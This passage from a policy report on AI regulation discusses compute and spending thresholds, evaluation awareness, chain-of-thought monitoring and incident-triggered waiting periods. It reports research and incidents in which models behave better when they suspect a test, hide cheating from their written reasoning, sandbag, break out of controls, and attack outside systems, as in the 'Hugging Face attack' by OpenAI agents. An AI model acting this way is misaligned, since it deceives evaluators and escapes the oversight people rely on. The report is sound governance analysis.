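
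| Yearly improvement | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the 2024 study | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3-fold | Low end of the range in *The Closing Window* | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | High end of the 2024 study | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
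| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Tenfold is a reasonable figure for planning, as long as nobody writes it into law.

Compute thresholds may stay effective for longer against small developers, because efficiency gains seem to be smaller in small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older design with the transformer, which helps most in large runs. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to modern models means extrapolating very far. It also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, including text generated by stronger models, which small developers can use too.

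Companies have meanwhile increased the compute in the largest training runs about fivefold a year. A rule covering the most advanced models at any given time would therefore need a rising threshold, from 10²⁶ FLOP now to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years. A rule against a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, would need a falling threshold, so the same number can't serve both rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold gap that tenfold annual improvement would cover in three years.

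Training compute is also a poorer guide to capability than it used to be, because a model can often do better by using more compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European, American and British thresholds do not account for this. It concludes that the thresholds are useful for choosing which models to examine but cannot govern what happens after training.

The rate of efficiency progress also affects how much time officials will have. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. AI would have to take over more research tasks and get more research out of each chip, and do both quickly enough. Research keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The share is 85% in the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and zero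 in the fifth with the slowest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so 49% is not a forecast. Still, regulators could use better measurements of efficiency to decide how often to revise a compute threshold and how urgently to prepare for an acceleration.

### Thresholds on capability or spending

A capability threshold remains effective when training gets cheaper. But regulators can measure capability properly only after training, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep compute as the first trigger and use capability tests to adjust it.

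Another option is to regulate companies by how much they spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. A rule for companies that spend over $1 billion a year would have missed Anthropic in 2023 but would easily cover it now, even if its training became much more efficient. The rule would also apply to research and internal use. It would avoid a problem Winter and Bullock see in the EU's AI Act, which often leaves it unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own obligations.

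Spending is a good basis for deciding which companies a speed limit covers, because speed limits target the leading companies anyway. But a spending threshold would not cover a small company that can reproduce last year's best model. The law could therefore cover any company that spent above a set amount or had a model above a capability threshold, and it would have to count related companies together. An agency could update both thresholds, though Winter and Bullock note that recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much of this authority Congress can delegate.

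### Tests that models recognise

Capability thresholds and safety cases both depend on tests, which become less informative when models can recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

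There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to act covertly against their instructions in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that they misbehaved less when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

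By February 2026 the problem was interfering with routine safety assessments. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its early tests, but the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

As models become more capable, tests of what a model can do remain more reliable than tests of how it will behave. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has the skill, whether or not it detected that the network was fake. If it fails, extra training can reveal a hidden skill. Evaluators have no equally good way to find out whether a model that behaves well in a test would behave well elsewhere.

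Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that reasoning may be incomplete. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which hints were added to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it.

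It is less clear whether this kind of monitoring is getting worse. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning worked much better than watching only its actions, and that OpenAI's training had not noticeably made this less effective. By November 2026, however, OpenAI was saying that its models became harder to monitor as they grew more capable. A second person who independently checked some of Ansari's ratings of how ready different methods were was also more pessimistic than Ansari about monitoring a model's reasoning.

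Regulators should use models' written reasoning while they can, but should not make it the only evidence for a safety case. They could also forbid companies to train models against what monitors find in that reasoning, because such training is known to make it unreliable. The AI Futures Project gives avoiding this training as an example of a safer but more expensive choice that an evidence gate would encourage.

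### Human review, restricted release, liability and defences

| Measure | AI is more capable than its overseers | The capability costs less | More people have it | Events outpace officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Weakens, because people approve work they cannot follow | Gets harder as the amount of work grows | Fails wherever nobody requires it | Works only if the AI has to wait for an answer |
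| Restricted release | Works only if the company can contain the model | Fails once others can afford to train one | Fails | Works briefly, because the company can act at once |
| Liability | Weakens if the damage could exceed what a company owns | Still works against large companies | Fails against people who are anonymous or have no money | Deters some harm, but courts act too late to stop it |
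| Societal defences | Depends on the defence | Still work | Still work, though attacks become more frequent | Work only if someone built them beforehand |

During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person working full time would need 29 weeks to read them at one minute each, and the attack lasted three days. People can do more good by reviewing a few large decisions, such as whether to begin a training run. If work has to stop until the reviewer answers, the review slows development even when the reviewer cannot follow the details. A requirement for human approval may therefore still slow development after it has stopped being much of a safety check.

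Restricted release gains roughly as much time as rivals need to catch up, which IFP puts at about eight months for Chinese and open-weight models. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Control is much harder after that. *The Closing Window* points out that a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few, and that the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen fivefold to tenfold a year.

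Societal defences hold up best when AI is cheap and widespread, because they do not depend on who the attacker is. But some work better than others against more capable attackers. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, which would mean a roughly 150-fold increase during its proposed three-year effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software. IFP also suggests using AI to rewrite old code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. This would remove whole classes of flaws, so even much more capable attackers could not exploit them.

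Biological defences are harder to improve quickly. A respirator can protect its wearer from many airborne diseases, including new ones, but someone has to manufacture and distribute it. IFP thinks attackers are held back more by a lack of knowledge, which AI can supply, so it expects AI to help attackers more than defenders.

### What to do now and what to leave to a trigger

Because measures fail at different times, governments can use some to gain time for others. *The Closing Window* helps decide which should come first. It lists the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could recover from each. Governments could reverse the political influence of AI companies, or persuade a country that had refused inspections to accept them. Finding chips that had spread widely would be difficult. Taking back a dangerous model after its release, or undoing an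 advance in algorithms, would be almost impossible.

This suggests protecting against the irreversible losses now and leaving more of the rest to triggers:

| When | Measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Incident reports, chip records, protection of model weights, pilot audits, work on defences | They take time to set up, and some losses are permanent |
| After a trigger | Waiting periods, caps on research compute, evidence gates | They cost more and need evidence that the danger is near |
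| Permanently | Reporting, security, defences, and the legal power to act | Dangerous models can appear again after any one slowdown ends |

The AI Futures Project favors slowing AI development aggressively once AI has automated coding. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The group warns that a government that waits for that point might change its mind, or might not agree that it has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous milestones.

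felipecalerof suggests combining several signs of an acceleration, such as how much AI raises researchers' productivity, what share of compute goes to running AI for internal research, and how fast the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising. Because officials may decide too slowly, felipecalerof also proposes two ways to act without a new decision. An automatic circuit-breaker would impose a limit as soon as a measurement crossed a threshold. Alternatively, officials could publish a schedule in advance, and limits would tighten or loosen according to it unless someone overrode them.

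### From an incident report to an evidence gate

Suppose Congress passed a law with the three stages below. The 72-hour reporting deadline comes from the Frontier Act and the 60-day wait comes from Amodei, but the other numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | A frontier developer learns that its model has broken into an outside system or escaped its controls, including during a test | The developer must report it to CAISI | 72 hours | An employee or embedded evaluator can report it instead, and the wait doubles to 120 days |
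| Waiting period | CAISI receives the report | CAISI's director, who can dismiss the report or order a 60-day wait | 7 days | The wait begins automatically |
| Evidence gate | The wait begins | An independent panel, which reviews the developer's safety case | The developer submits by day 30, and the panel rules by the end of the wait | The restriction continues, but a court can order the panel to rule within 14 days |

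During the wait, the company could not use that model, or a more capable one, for research on its successors. It could keep using older models and serving customers. If the panel accepted the safety case, the company could resume the research under the case's conditions. If the panel rejected it, the restriction would continue until the company submitted a better one.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. If this law had been in force and OpenAI had learned of the attack that day, its report would have been due by 24 July, and CAISI would have had until 31 July to respond. Even if CAISI had done nothing, the wait would have lasted until 29 September. Another OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September, nine days before the wait would have ended. OpenAI would have had to file a second report, and the panel could have considered both failures together.

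The defaults would matter most when the government was divided or unwilling to act. If the company could continue until the panel ruled, a president who thought the danger was a hoax could defeat the law by leaving the panel's seats empty. If the company instead had to stop until the panel ruled, it would press the government to fill them. But a hostile administration could then leave seats empty to punish a company, and a court order for the panel to rule would be useless if the panel had no members. The law would need reserve members who could serve without the president's approval.

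According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. Congress could make that report trigger the same process that an incident would, so the process could start before an attack.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose regulators check 100 models a year, and two are dangerous. Their trigger catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It would raise about seven alarms a year, about five of them false, and would miss a dangerous model about once every five years. If regulators acted only when two independent signals, each as accurate as this trigger, both flagged a model, they would have a false alarm about once every four years but miss a dangerous model about once every two and a half years.

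Responding in stages can ease this trade-off. One signal could trigger a short wait, which does relatively little harm if it proves unnecessary, and a second could trigger an evidence gate. The signals have to be different in kind, because a model that can detect when it is being tested might pass two tests for the same reason. Regulators should therefore combine tests with other evidence, such as incident reports or logs of what the model did in ordinary use.

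Companies might also stop looking for incidents if every report led to a wait. In the worked example, a company waits 60 days if it reports an incident and 120 if it is caught hiding one, so hiding shortens the expected wait unless the chance of getting caught is at least one half. If that chance were only one in five, the longer wait would have to exceed 300 days to deter companies from hiding incidents. Congress could add large fines instead, and better access for evaluators would raise the chance of discovery. The law could also exempt minor near misses from the wait, so that companies could report them without a penalty, as pilots do.

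### How regulators could use AI

An agency with a few hundred staff could not read the records of thousands of AI agents by itself. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could help with audits and perhaps do some of them alone. AI auditors could, for example, search a company's research for signs that it had trained a model to do badly on tests. Their memories could be wiped afterwards, which would protect trade secrets better than using human auditors, who might later work for a rival. AI auditors would also improve as AI did, as long as regulators kept access to good models.

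AI auditors are not yet reliable enough to replace people. The agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, for example, showed much worse judgment than a human researcher would have. An auditor may also share the weaknesses of the model it checks, especially if the same company made both. Regulators could reduce these problems by using models from several companies, planting known violations in the records to see how many the auditors miss, and having people check a random sample of the files that AI has cleared.

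A government with capable AI auditors could also use them against its opponents. Winter and Bullock suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that follow the law. Researchers would measure how reliably each system refused illegal orders, and officials could not use systems that did badly. As with other tests, though, a system that recognised it was being tested might refuse an illegal order from an examiner but obey the same order from an official.
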